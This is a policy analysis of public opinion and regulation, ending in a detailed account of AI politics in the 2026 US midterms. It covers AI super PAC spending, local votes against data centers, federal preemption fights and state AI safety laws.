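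The other reading is that fear of nuclear power, a small risk, left Americans with a larger one from coal. Utilities that didn't build reactors mostly burned coal instead, and coal smoke kills people every year even without an accident. Severnini (2017) studied a switch from nuclear to coal in *Impacts of Nuclear Plant Shutdown on Coal-Fired Power Generation and Infant Health in the Tennessee Valley in the 1980s*. The Tennessee Valley Authority had shut two nuclear plants in 1985 over safety problems, when regulators were watching closely because of Three Mile Island. Coal plants made up the shortfall, air pollution rose around them, and babies born in the most affected places weighed less.

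Both readings can be true of different rules. Training operators was cheap and fixed a fault that had nearly caused a disaster. The evacuation rule let a county block a finished plant, regardless of how likely an accident was. Public fear is only partly responsible for the consequences of not building reactors, because utilities had largely stopped ordering them for financial reasons.

### GM crops in Europe

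European shoppers did not always object to GM food. In 1996 two British supermarket chains began selling tomato purée made from GM tomatoes. The tins were clearly labelled, cost less than ordinary purée, and sold well.

That March, the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease". Ministers had told the public for years that beef was safe. In the autumn, American soybeans arrived in European ports unlabelled, with GM and conventional beans mixed together. GM soya could then end up in a large share of processed food, and shoppers had no way to avoid it. Some of the officials who called GM soya safe had also said that beef was safe.

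Attention to GM food peaked in Britain in early 1999. The scientist Árpád Pusztai had said on television the previous August that GM potatoes stunted the growth of rats, and his institute had suspended him. The Royal Society later judged his experiments too flawed to support any conclusion, but by then newspapers were campaigning against "Frankenstein food". Within months, supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own brands without waiting for a law, because worried customers could shop elsewhere.

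Americans had been eating the same GM soybeans since the same harvest. In *Worlds Apart?* (1999), Gaskell, Bauer and colleagues found that Americans trusted their food regulators more than Europeans did, while press coverage had grown more in Europe. The United States had had no equivalent of BSE. The Food and Drug Administration had also decided in 1992 that most GM foods needed no special label, so shoppers had little to notice or reject. In 2000 a GM maize approved only for animal feed turned up in taco shells, and companies recalled hundreds of products, but the scare didn't halt approvals.

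In Europe, governments halted new genetically modified (GM) crops. In June 1999 five countries, including France and Italy, said they would block new GM crops until the European Union (EU) had stricter rules. The EU approved none between October 1998 and May 2004. New laws required companies to trace GM ingredients from farm to shop and to label food in which more than 0.9% of an ingredient was GM. A World Trade Organization panel ruled in 2006 that the EU had unduly delayed approvals. In 2015 the EU let member states ban the growing of a GM crop even if EU scientists had found it safe, and more than half of them did so.

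Europe's caution can be defended. People had good reason to distrust official assurances in 1996, and labels at least let them choose. The delay also gave the British government time to run large field trials. In 2003 these showed that fields of GM beet and oilseed rape, managed with the weedkillers that the crops could tolerate, had fewer wild plants and insects than conventional fields, while fields of GM maize had more. If farmers had adopted the crops without delay, officials would have learned this much later, if at all.

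The case against Europe's rules on GM food is that the feared harm to health never appeared. *Genetically Engineered Crops*, a review by the US National Academies of Sciences (2016), found no substantiated evidence that GM foods on the market were riskier to eat than conventional ones, but it confirmed that weeds and insects had evolved resistance in many places. The rules also affected countries far from Europe. In 2002 Zambia refused GM maize as food aid during a hunger crisis, partly because of health fears and partly to protect its exports to European buyers.

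Some of the rules on GM crops are hard to defend whether or not the crops are safe. European farmers feed their animals imported soya, most of it GM, while many of their governments forbid them to grow GM crops. Shops don't have to label the meat as coming from animals fed on GM crops. If GM crops are dangerous to eat, the rules leave a large gap, and if the crops are safe, the bans on growing them need some other justification.

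### Why did these disputes stay open?

Opponents of GM food had an easy way to punish decision-makers, which supporters of net neutrality lacked. When shoppers avoided GM food, a supermarket manager could see sales fall within a week. An FCC commissioner could ignore four million letters and keep the job, and voters who wanted to punish Congress over the issue instead had to give up whatever else they wanted from it. People angry at crypto after FTX collapsed had even fewer clear targets, at least until candidates in 2026 began attacking opponents for taking the industry's money.

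How easily a rule can be reversed also depends on who makes it. A commission of five needed only three votes to adopt net neutrality and the same number to repeal it. A law would have been much harder to pass or reverse, since most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate. That requirement stopped the Clarity Act. It will also protect the stablecoin law, which the crypto industry won while its allies were in power, from the Democrats who have now taken Congress. California's second privacy initiative gave the public similar protection against reversal.

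Rules can also be too hard to change. After a referendum in 1980, a year after the Three Mile Island accident, Sweden's parliament resolved to close every reactor by 2010. By 2010 most of the reactors were still running, climate change had become a major concern, and parliament voted to allow new reactors on the old sites. In the EU, a court ruled in 2018 that the 2001 rules on genetically modified organisms also covered crops made by newer gene-editing methods, some of which make changes that could occur naturally. The European Commission proposed looser rules for many of these crops in 2023, but negotiators did not reach even a provisional deal until December 2025.

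One remedy is to write a review date into the law, or to tie its strictness to evidence of harm. Operators at a nuclear plant would still need training, for instance, but a ban on new plants would lapse unless legislators renewed it. But a review gives the industry a second chance to influence the law when most voters are no longer following the issue.

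## Did money or voters shape AI politics in the 2026 elections?

Voters seem to have shaped the politics of data centers more than money did in 2026, but neither clearly prevailed in the debate over how to regulate AI itself. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). They spent much of it against each other, and most of the Republicans they backed in close general-election races lost. On election day, towns in ten states voted against data centers almost everywhere the question was on the ballot, although few people said AI had decided their vote for Congress.

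### Who was spending, and what did they want?

Two networks did most of the spending. One of them, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million in backing. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave $25 million. The network supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state AI laws, a policy known as preemption. It spends on Democrats through a super PAC called Think Big and on Republicans through another called American Mission.

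Public First started a few months later to oppose it. Public First wants stronger safeguards and also has one super PAC for each party, Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* reports that in February 2026 OpenAI's rival Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to a related nonprofit, Public First Action, which opposes federal attempts to freeze state AI laws without adequate federal safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the gift on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave Public First $1 million.

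Both networks therefore rely on people who build AI or invest in it, so a victory for Public First would not mean that voters had prevailed over money. The 2012 fight over online piracy similarly had a rich industry on each side.

Several smaller groups also took part. Meta funded super PACs concerned with AI policy in Texas and California, and joined Google in backing another that focused on California's legislature. The crypto billionaire Chris Larsen funded You Can Push Back, which supports regulating AI. The conservative group Alliance for a Better Future supported Republican Senate candidates. The Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as a group of workers and activists, wanted stronger rules.

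The networks' ads often avoided AI, as in Illinois, where they mostly featured promises to fight Trump. Some did address AI regulation. An early ad against the New York candidate Alex Bores warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation". In Kansas, Alliance for a Better Future praised AI but warned that left-wing politicians such as Bernie Sanders would regulate it for their own benefit.

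### The fight over Alex Bores

The most expensive contest over AI was a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state legislator who had once worked for the software company Palantir, entered the race in October 2025 to replace Jerry Nadler, who was retiring from Congress. Bores had co-sponsored New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. The district is so Democratic that the winner of the primary would probably take the seat.

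Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Larsen's group had added nearly $2 million by the eve of the vote. Citation Needed, the technology critic Molly White's newsletter, tracks spending by AI and crypto super PACs and reports $19.2 million for Bores and $8.2 million against him. Outside groups of all kinds spent more than $40 million, which made the race the most expensive House primary of the cycle.

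Bores lost on June 23, finishing second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

Leading the Future got the result it wanted, but it's hard to attribute that to money when the losing side had more than twice as much. Voters didn't reject AI regulation either, since someone who cared a great deal about AI safety could have voted for either of the top two candidates and chosen between them on other grounds, such as housing or experience. The result doesn't show how many people based their vote on AI, or whether Bores would have done better if neither network had gotten involved in his race.

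The attacks may have helped Bores in one respect. Michigan Public reported just before the primary that the flood of ads, mailers and texts seemed mainly to have raised his profile in a crowded field. Bores later told *The Intercept* that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A losing candidate has reason to say so, but donors do risk drawing attention to the issue they care about when their ads mention it.

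White argued before the vote that the networks cared less about one junior member of Congress than about the message to other candidates. That message was mixed. A politician considering supporting an AI safety law now knows that Leading the Future may spend $8 million to stop her, but also that a rival network may spend nearly twice as much to defend her, which weakens the threat.

### Did AI money win close races in November?

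The general-election results look much more like a Democratic wave than voters' judgment of either network. The table combines Sataua's and White's figures for seven competitive races and includes some money the groups spent in the primaries.

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) from Leading the Future's Republican arm and a pro-data-center group | Graham lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
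| Montana, 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) from Leading the Future | Flint conceded, trailing 45.7% to 51.5% |
| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) from Leading the Future, $612,000 against her from the Guardrails Alliance | Buckhout conceded, trailing 46.8% to 50.1% |
| Florida, 25th District | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) from Leading the Future, $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) from Public First | Moskowitz won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
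| Colorado, 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) from Public First | Evans lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) from Public First | Marques lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) from Public First | Ricketts won, 50.3% to 43.7% |

Leading the Future's side won one of its four races, and Public First's side won two of its four. But Democrats won all six races in which a Democrat was a main candidate, regardless of which network supported or opposed them. Ricketts, the only Republican in the table who won, faced an independent. Alliance for a Better Future spent about $2 million on Republican Senate candidates in Michigan, Iowa, Maine and Kansas, and all four lost.

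AI money became an issue in South Carolina's Senate race. Darline Graham, who took over the seat of her late brother, Lindsey Graham, in July, said in an August debate, "We need to build data centers." Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, set up a website called DataCenterDarline.com. A group that supports Democrats ran an ad saying that "data centers are bankrolling her campaign, so they get no regulations", according to *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026).

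The $4.8 million may have lost Graham votes. But Republicans lost Senate seats that year in other states where they normally win, including Texas and Kansas, and nobody can say how she would have done without the donations or the nickname.

### Why does a win rate not show influence?

A super PAC can raise its win rate by backing likely winners, as Fairshake seems to have done in 2024. Suppose a group supports 90 candidates who are certain to win and ten in close races, and seven of those ten lose. It can then advertise a 93% win rate even if its support changed none of the results.

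Fairshake claimed a success rate of about 92% in 2026. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites, but only ten of 18 competitive ones. In *Election results*, White shows that AI and crypto groups met their goals in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats (91%), but only 72% of their primary money was on the winning side.

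A poor record in close races doesn't prove that money had no influence either. A group's spending might turn a hopeless race into a narrow defeat, which would still count as a loss. It might also scare a politician into staying quiet about AI, and she wouldn't appear in the figures because nobody spent money against her. Researchers would need to compare otherwise similar races with and without AI money to measure its effect on votes. To measure its effect on politicians, they would also need to know what those politicians would have done without the threat of spending.

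White's combined totals for the AI and crypto industries are also a poor guide to how AI money fared. By the morning after the election, the industries' side had lost nine of the 12 competitive races that had been called. They had spent $74.7 million on those nine races, but most of it was crypto money spent against Sherrod Brown in Ohio.

The AI networks mostly stayed out of close general-election races. Sledge analyzed election filings and found that the networks put $50.7 million into primaries, and that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election. By October 26, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million. By the end of the campaign it had spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats, and had just over $20 million left. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics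 was clearly not working.

Sledge's interviewees thought the companies had realised how unpopular AI had become. If so, voters had limited what the companies could do with their money, even though most voters weren't choosing a candidate because of AI. But there are other reasons to spend this way. The experiments that Kalla and Broockman collected suggest that campaigns persuade people more easily in primaries, and a donation to a safe incumbent can win goodwill without affecting the result. Unspent money can also be used to threaten the next Congress.

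### How did data centers do on the ballot?

By the most widely quoted count, voters decided 41 local contests about data centers on November 3, and the side opposing development won 40. According to Mills, voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have supported or eased construction. The side opposing development lost only in Harwood, North Dakota.

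The Harwood vote is weak evidence that residents wanted a data center. About 75% of 430 voters rejected the measure, according to *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026). The measure would have required an independent review and a public hearing before the town approved large industrial projects, but its text didn't mention data centers.

Lundry counted 47 measures and 46 wins for the restrictive side in his own tracker, Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The counts probably differ because the trackers used different rules about what to include. Lundry's included zoning referendums on data center sites and requirements for voter approval that were written to stop a data center. The votes continued an earlier pattern. Ballotpedia (2026), an online encyclopedia of American politics, reported in August that the restrictive side had won all four of the local measures decided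 by then.

The restrictive side took 73% of the roughly 260,000 votes cast across Lundry's 47 measures. In Wilmington, Ohio, residents collected enough signatures to challenge the council's rezoning of about 546 acres for data centers. About 80% of voters chose to overturn the rezoning, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed over the summer. In Ashville, Ohio, a similar majority overturned the village's agreement with a company that planned two data centers and a gas plant.

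The restrictive side did best when the question was about data centers themselves.

| What voters were deciding | Measures | Average vote for the restrictive side |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on whether to allow data centers | 10 | 81% |
| A specific project | 6 | 79% |
| A ban on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| A moratorium or pause | 7 | 74% |
| A ban above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
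| General rules for approving development | 5 | 51% |

The remaining measure, in Perry, Ohio, set conditions for data centers that wanted a tax break, and 87% of voters approved it. Lundry concludes that people vote against a data center they can picture but are less sure about a procedure. This is plausible, although different towns voted on different measures, and people may dislike zoning or extra hearings for reasons unrelated to data centers.

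These towns aren't a random sample of the country, since most had a proposed project nearby or residents angry enough to organise. But opinion elsewhere is similar. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities nationally and in every closely fought Senate state opposed having a data center in their community. Lundry, citing the CBS exit poll, puts national opposition at 76% of all voters, 87% of Democrats, 78% of independents and 62% of Republicans.

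Opposition to data centers also depends on how close they are. In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centers nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% in their own town. Presumably, many of these voters would accept a data center elsewhere.

### Why could AI rank last while these measures passed?

A ballot measure lets people vote on one issue without weighing it against others. In a race for Congress, someone who dislikes data centers also has to consider prices, the war, the candidates and their parties. So voters can reject a data center by a landslide even though Cygnal found that 1% of people gave AI as the reason for their vote.

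Suppose 1,000 people vote in a town, 750 of them oppose a data center, and 4% of those 750 would change their vote for Congress because of it. A ballot measure to ban the data center would pass by 750 to 250. In the race for Congress, opposition to it would change at most 30 votes, and fewer if some of those 30 voters already preferred the candidate who agrees with them. In terms of the earlier model of a candidate choosing between a donor and voters, the result of a ballot measure depends only on *d*, the balance of opinion, while a candidate race also depends on *s*, the share who would switch.

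The CBS exit poll fits this explanation. Most Republicans opposed a data center in their area, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

Estimates of how much data centers affected votes for Congress vary widely with the wording of the question. In NBC's exit poll, 56% called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor, and in the AP Voter Poll about a quarter called AI data centers crucial. But in an October survey that OpenAI paid for, the polling firm TrueDot asked 1,952 registered voters which issue was most important to their vote. Data centers ranked 14th of 15 issues, named by 3%.

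TrueDot also ran an experiment that helps explain the gap. It asked a random half of its sample how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked "how much" only if they said yes. Of everyone in that half, only 33% said data centers had influenced their vote. Because the split was random, OpenAI's funding is unlikely to explain the 24-point difference. People seem more likely to say an issue influenced their vote when the question assumes it did.

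NBC's 56% also looks less significant next to its results for other issues. About 90% of voters called government corruption a crucial or major factor, 89% said the same of the cost of living, and 74% said the same of the war in Iran.

Data centers may still have changed some results. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) points out that even 3% is far more than would have named data centers in 2024, and that some voters angry about prices blamed data centers for their electricity bills. Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had taken a hard line on data centers, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called his opponent, Senator Jon Husted, "the face of data centers" and beat him by about five points.

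However, Reason also reports that Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. It attributes this to Republicans having turned against data centers too, so the issue no longer set the candidates apart. Democrats in harder races may also have been more willing to try the message, which would make it look less effective than it was.

Researchers at the University of Massachusetts suggest in *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) that Republicans' links with an unpopular industry may have contributed to their defeat. CBS found that most people who opposed data centers voted for Democrats. But Democrats were already more likely to oppose data centers, so the same pattern would appear even if the issue had changed nobody's vote.

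### Is a vote against a data center a vote about AI risk?

Public concern about data centers is mostly about things other than AI risk. When TrueDot asked people what worried them about data centers, 23% said higher electricity bills, 15% harm from AI, 15% strain on the power grid and 13% water use. The 15% who named harm from AI could have meant job losses or surveillance as easily as extinction.

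Other surveys rank different local worries first. The Massachusetts researchers asked people in August to explain their opposition in their own words. The environment came up in 28% of answers, and quality of life, including noise, in 15%. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) describes an April poll in which effects on community life mattered more to many Americans than power bills. PBS News' *Data center controversies have transformed midterms* reports that conservative farmers and ranchers joined left-leaning environmental groups over drought, pollution and shrinking farmland. The same alliances could form against factories or warehouses.

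Feelings about AI seem to strengthen opposition to data centers. In the *Newsweek* webinar that Mills describes, Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily said that broader anxiety about AI affected how people saw the buildings. The pollster Brent Buchanan had heard people in focus groups call data centers "soulless" places where "nobody actually works", and some wondered whether the centers would be used for surveillance. Hearing that data centers support GPS and Netflix did little to persuade some people, because those services already worked.

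Some of the anger was about being ignored. In TrueDot's survey, 28% said that "politicians aren't listening" had affected their vote, more than the 23% who cited data centers. This is closer to complaining that donors have too much influence than to fearing AI. It may help explain why voters in Wilmington overruled their council even though there was apparently no longer a project to stop.

These voters' motive affects which policies would satisfy them. Husted sponsored a bill to stop households and small businesses from paying for grid upgrades that AI data centers need. A law like that could address the most common worry in TrueDot's survey without requiring any safety tests of AI models.

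### Which politicians changed their position before the vote?

Many candidates became more critical of data centers well before November. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* describes a *Washington Post* analysis of candidates' online posts from 2024 to 2026. Posts about data centers went from mostly positive to strongly negative in both parties, and Republicans' posts were more negative than Democrats'. Candidates complained about electricity costs, land, water and a lack of jobs.

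Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, grew more sceptical of data centers as the election approached. Andrew Mamo, who had advised Democratic campaigns in Texas, took this as a sign of growing public resistance, but acknowledged he hadn't seen either governor's internal polling. The governors may also have responded to complaints from utilities or local officials, or learned more about what the projects would cost.

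Husted's case offers better evidence of political pressure. He had welcomed data centers as Ohio's lieutenant governor, then became more critical of them in the Senate. According to Lundry, Senate Republicans' campaign committee reportedly called data centers "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck" in an August memo. The memo shows that people whose job was to get him elected thought voters cared about the issue, though it doesn't prove why he changed his position.

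Politicians who changed position did not always win. Shapiro was re-elected, but Husted lost, and Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to halt approvals of new data centers. Abbott and Husted were Republicans in a very bad year for their party, and voters may not have believed their late changes of mind.

These shifts were also a limited loss for AI companies, because a governor can demand that data centers pay for their own electricity and still oppose safety rules for the models that run in them. Politicians could judge what voters wanted on data centers from angry residents, lopsided local votes and their own parties' polling. They had much less evidence of what voters wanted on rules for AI models, which the two networks had spent most of their money fighting over.

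## Has public attention changed AI law and party positions?

Public attention has changed what American politicians say about AI more than it has changed the law. Attempts to override state AI laws have failed in Congress, but state officials and organised campaigners did more to stop them than ordinary voters did. California and New York passed their main AI safety laws with little public attention, and the most ambitious federal bills have not become law. Since the November midterms, leading Democrats have competed to show that they have a plan for AI, although most of their voters voted for them for other reasons.

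### The moratorium and the 99–1 vote

The fight over preemption is the best test of whether public attention matters, because many AI companies and investors wanted preemption and its supporters tried repeatedly to get it.

In May 2025 the House passed President Trump's main tax and spending bill by 215 votes to 214. A short provision in it would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, later said she hadn't known about the provision and would have voted no if she had.

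In the Senate, Ted Cruz turned the moratorium into a condition on federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, objected, partly because her state had a law protecting musicians from AI copies of their voices. On June 29 she and Cruz agreed on a five-year version with exemptions for child safety laws and laws like Tennessee's. Children's advocates and allies of Trump such as Steve Bannon attacked the deal, and Blackburn abandoned it the next day. Early on July 1, senators voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

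That margin exaggerates the opposition. All 47 members of the Democratic caucus were against the moratorium, so four Republican votes were enough to remove it. Once Cruz had lost those four, other Republicans had nothing to gain by defending it, and Cruz voted to remove it too. The vote still encouraged people who wanted AI rules. Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025) describes bills on AI safety and job losses from both parties that year, including some that followed the vote.

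### Who defeated it?

State officials probably did the most to defeat the moratorium. Forty attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors signed letters opposing it. They had a direct interest, since the moratorium would have stopped them from enforcing laws their own legislatures had passed. It is also harder for a Republican senator to dismiss a letter from her own state's Republican governor than a complaint from Democrats.

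Organised groups supplied the pressure at the end, after Blackburn had agreed to a compromise. Nobody outside her office knows exactly why she changed her mind. She announced a run for governor of Tennessee a month later, so she may also have considered how voters there would see the deal.

A YouGov survey for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, found voters against the moratorium by about three to one, so its defeat matched public opinion. But most voters had probably not noticed the moratorium, since public arguments about the bill were mostly about taxes and Medicaid, and even a member of Congress could vote for the moratorium without noticing it. Schattschneider's idea that the losing side tries to bring in a third party fits the case well, except that the third party was mainly governors and attorneys general rather than voters.

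The moratorium's supporters also had the harder task. States already had the power to regulate AI, so supporters had to change the law, and Baumgartner and his colleagues found that money is more useful for blocking changes than for winning them.

### From the defence bill to the courts

Republican leaders tried again that autumn to block state AI laws. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025) describes reports that House leaders were considering adding preemption to the annual defence bill. Trump backed the idea online the next day. By early December, Republican leaders had given up on adding it to the bill, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

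Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order on December 11, 2025. The order directed the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court, and it cut off some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Axios' *Senate Dems fight back on Trump's AI order* (2025) reports that Senator Ed Markey responded with a bill to stop the administration from spending federal money on the order.

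An executive order can't repeal a state law, which is why the privacy group EPIC argued that Trump had no authority to "eliminate" such laws. But a lawsuit or the loss of money can persuade a state to weaken or drop its law. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over it, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC said the replacement removed many important safety and testing requirements.

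Colorado may have been heading that way already. Polis had expressed doubts about the 2024 law when he signed it, and legislators had postponed it in 2025. Still, the law's opponents got much of what they wanted in one state, with far less national attention than the Senate vote.

| Date | Attempt to limit state AI laws | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May–July 2025 | Ten-year moratorium in the tax and spending bill | The Senate removed it, 99–1 |
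| November–December 2025 | Preemption in the defence bill | Republican leaders dropped it |
| December 2025 | Trump's executive order | Lawsuits and funding threats, but it repealed no state law |
| June 2026 | Draft bill with three years of preemption | Its sponsors followed it with a different bill in July |
| July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission statement that some state laws conflict with federal rules | The agency asked for public comments |
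| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | One of its two lead sponsors is rewriting it to protect stronger state laws |

### A trade between safety rules and preemption

By 2026, some supporters of preemption were offering federal safety rules in return. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democratic partner before he persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Trahan wrote that the announcement of the cybersecurity capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her. If so, the announcement changed a legislator's position directly, without voters having to notice it first.

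Their June draft, the Great American AI Act, would have required companies building the most advanced ("frontier") models to publish safety information, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It would also have restricted state laws for three years. The law firm DLA Piper warned in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the draft could override three state laws on frontier developers. One safety group objected that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

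On July 23 Obernolte, Trahan and four others proposed the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes requirements, including independent audits, that depend on the developer's size. In return, states could not place new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. They could still protect minors and set rules for businesses that use AI.

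Compromises on overriding state AI laws have repeatedly exempted laws that protect children. Blackburn's deal with Cruz protected state laws on children, some Republicans wanted the defence bill to spare laws on children and fraud, and the FRONTIER Act protects laws on minors. State laws on catastrophic risk have had no such protection. Legislators seem more willing to override a rule when they don't expect parents to complain, although a national standard also makes more sense for a model sold in every state than for something like a school's use of chatbots.

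On November 19, after the midterms, Trahan called for "floor preemption", in which federal law sets a minimum and states can keep stronger laws. California gives AI companies 15 days to report most serious safety incidents, while New York's law gives them 72 hours. If Congress chose 15 days, New York's deadline would stand under a federal floor but not under full preemption. With a floor, someone would still have to decide which of two differently designed laws is more protective. Companies would also have to follow the strictest state in each area, which is much of what they want to avoid.

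### What did the midterms change?

The election probably did more to weaken preemption than public attention to AI did. Rijo (2026) writes in *Democrats win Congress* that the result upended Republican plans to override state AI and privacy laws. Cygnal's 1% figure suggests that most people did not vote on AI, but voters who cared about prices or disliked Trump changed who will write AI law.

*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) makes this argument and predicts a bill in the first few months of 2027 that would be stronger than the FRONTIER Act and would require testing and approval of the most powerful models. On election night, Democrats seemed on course for up to 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats. With 56 senators, they would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require.

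A veto is a much bigger obstacle. Trump said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). Overriding him takes two thirds of each chamber, so even with those numbers Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. Hashim thinks Trump might sign a strong bill, because he hates losing and companies will probably tone down their opposition, but this prediction depends on guesses about how Trump would react to a defeat. Londono, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, sees the veto as a reason to expect lighter rules (2026, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*).

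A deal is possible because each side wants something it can't easily get alone. In *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, Jung (2026) argued in June that preemption would need support from both parties even though all three branches of government were involved. That support is even more necessary now that Democrats have won both chambers. Democrats need Trump's signature or many Republican votes.

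### Thousands of lobbyists and a 6% guess

Companies will have many lobbyists working on any such deal. Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI* counted more than 3,500 people who reported lobbying on AI at least once in 2025, or six to seven for every member of Congress. That number had grown by nearly 170% in three years, and the number lobbying on data centers had grown by 500%. The US Chamber of Commerce had 91 AI lobbyists, Microsoft had 63 and Meta had 55.

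The count includes anyone who reported lobbying on AI even once, so a hospital company's lobbyist who raised it in one meeting counts the same as someone who works on nothing else. It also doesn't record what each lobbyist wanted. Software and services companies accounted for only 30% of the total, and the lobbyists' clients often have conflicting interests. But industry lobbyists clearly outnumber those working for consumer and safety groups. The 30 biggest employers of AI lobbyists were all companies or their trade associations, as were 91 of the biggest 100.

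Congressional staff didn't expect much pressure from voters on AI. In April, 6% of senior staff told Punchbowl News that AI and data centers would be among voters' top issues (7% of Democratic staff and 5% of Republican staff). More chose energy (14%), and some of them may have been thinking of data centers' effect on electricity bills.

Business should do well in the conditions that Culpepper calls quiet politics, and to some extent it did. There was still no federal AI safety law by the midterms. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported in September that the only AI measure Congress might plausibly pass before the election was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs. But business did not get federal preemption of state AI laws.

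### Laws that few people watched

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. The law protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

SB 1047, an earlier and tougher California bill, had received far more attention. The 2024 bill would have required developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models, and would have let the state sue companies that failed to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm. Elon Musk and many Hollywood actors supported it, while OpenAI, Meta and several Democratic members of Congress opposed it. Newsom vetoed it, then asked a group of experts for advice. The bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, wrote SB 53 with their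 report in mind. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 shortly before it passed.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December only after legislators agreed to changes that brought it closer to California's law. The changes removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the maximum fine to $3 million, but kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

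These laws are evidence against the idea that legislation can pass against an industry's wishes only when the public is paying attention. A few legislators and advocacy groups got rules that much of the industry had resisted. But both governors removed the parts most likely to stop a model's release and signed versions that the leading companies could accept. Low public attention didn't prevent legislation, but it may have made the laws politically easier to weaken, since neither governor had much reason to fear that voters would notice the difference.

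The contrast with SB 1047 doesn't show that attention was harmful, because SB 1047 also would have required more. Most of the attention to it came from technology companies, celebrities and politicians, and there is little sign that many Californians would have changed their vote over it.

### Bills written for a wider audience

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a bill to halt construction of new AI data centers nationwide until Congress passed laws to protect workers, consumers and the environment and to ensure that AI is safe. The bill therefore uses a local grievance that many voters understand, data center construction, to press for much broader regulation.

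The bill did not pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The idea has done better in state and local politics, where voters approved restrictions in nearly every town that considered them. According to Hashim, Goldman Sachs warned investors after the midterms that short-term state moratoria could affect about 45% of planned growth in American data center capacity, though little of that effect could be credited to Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez.

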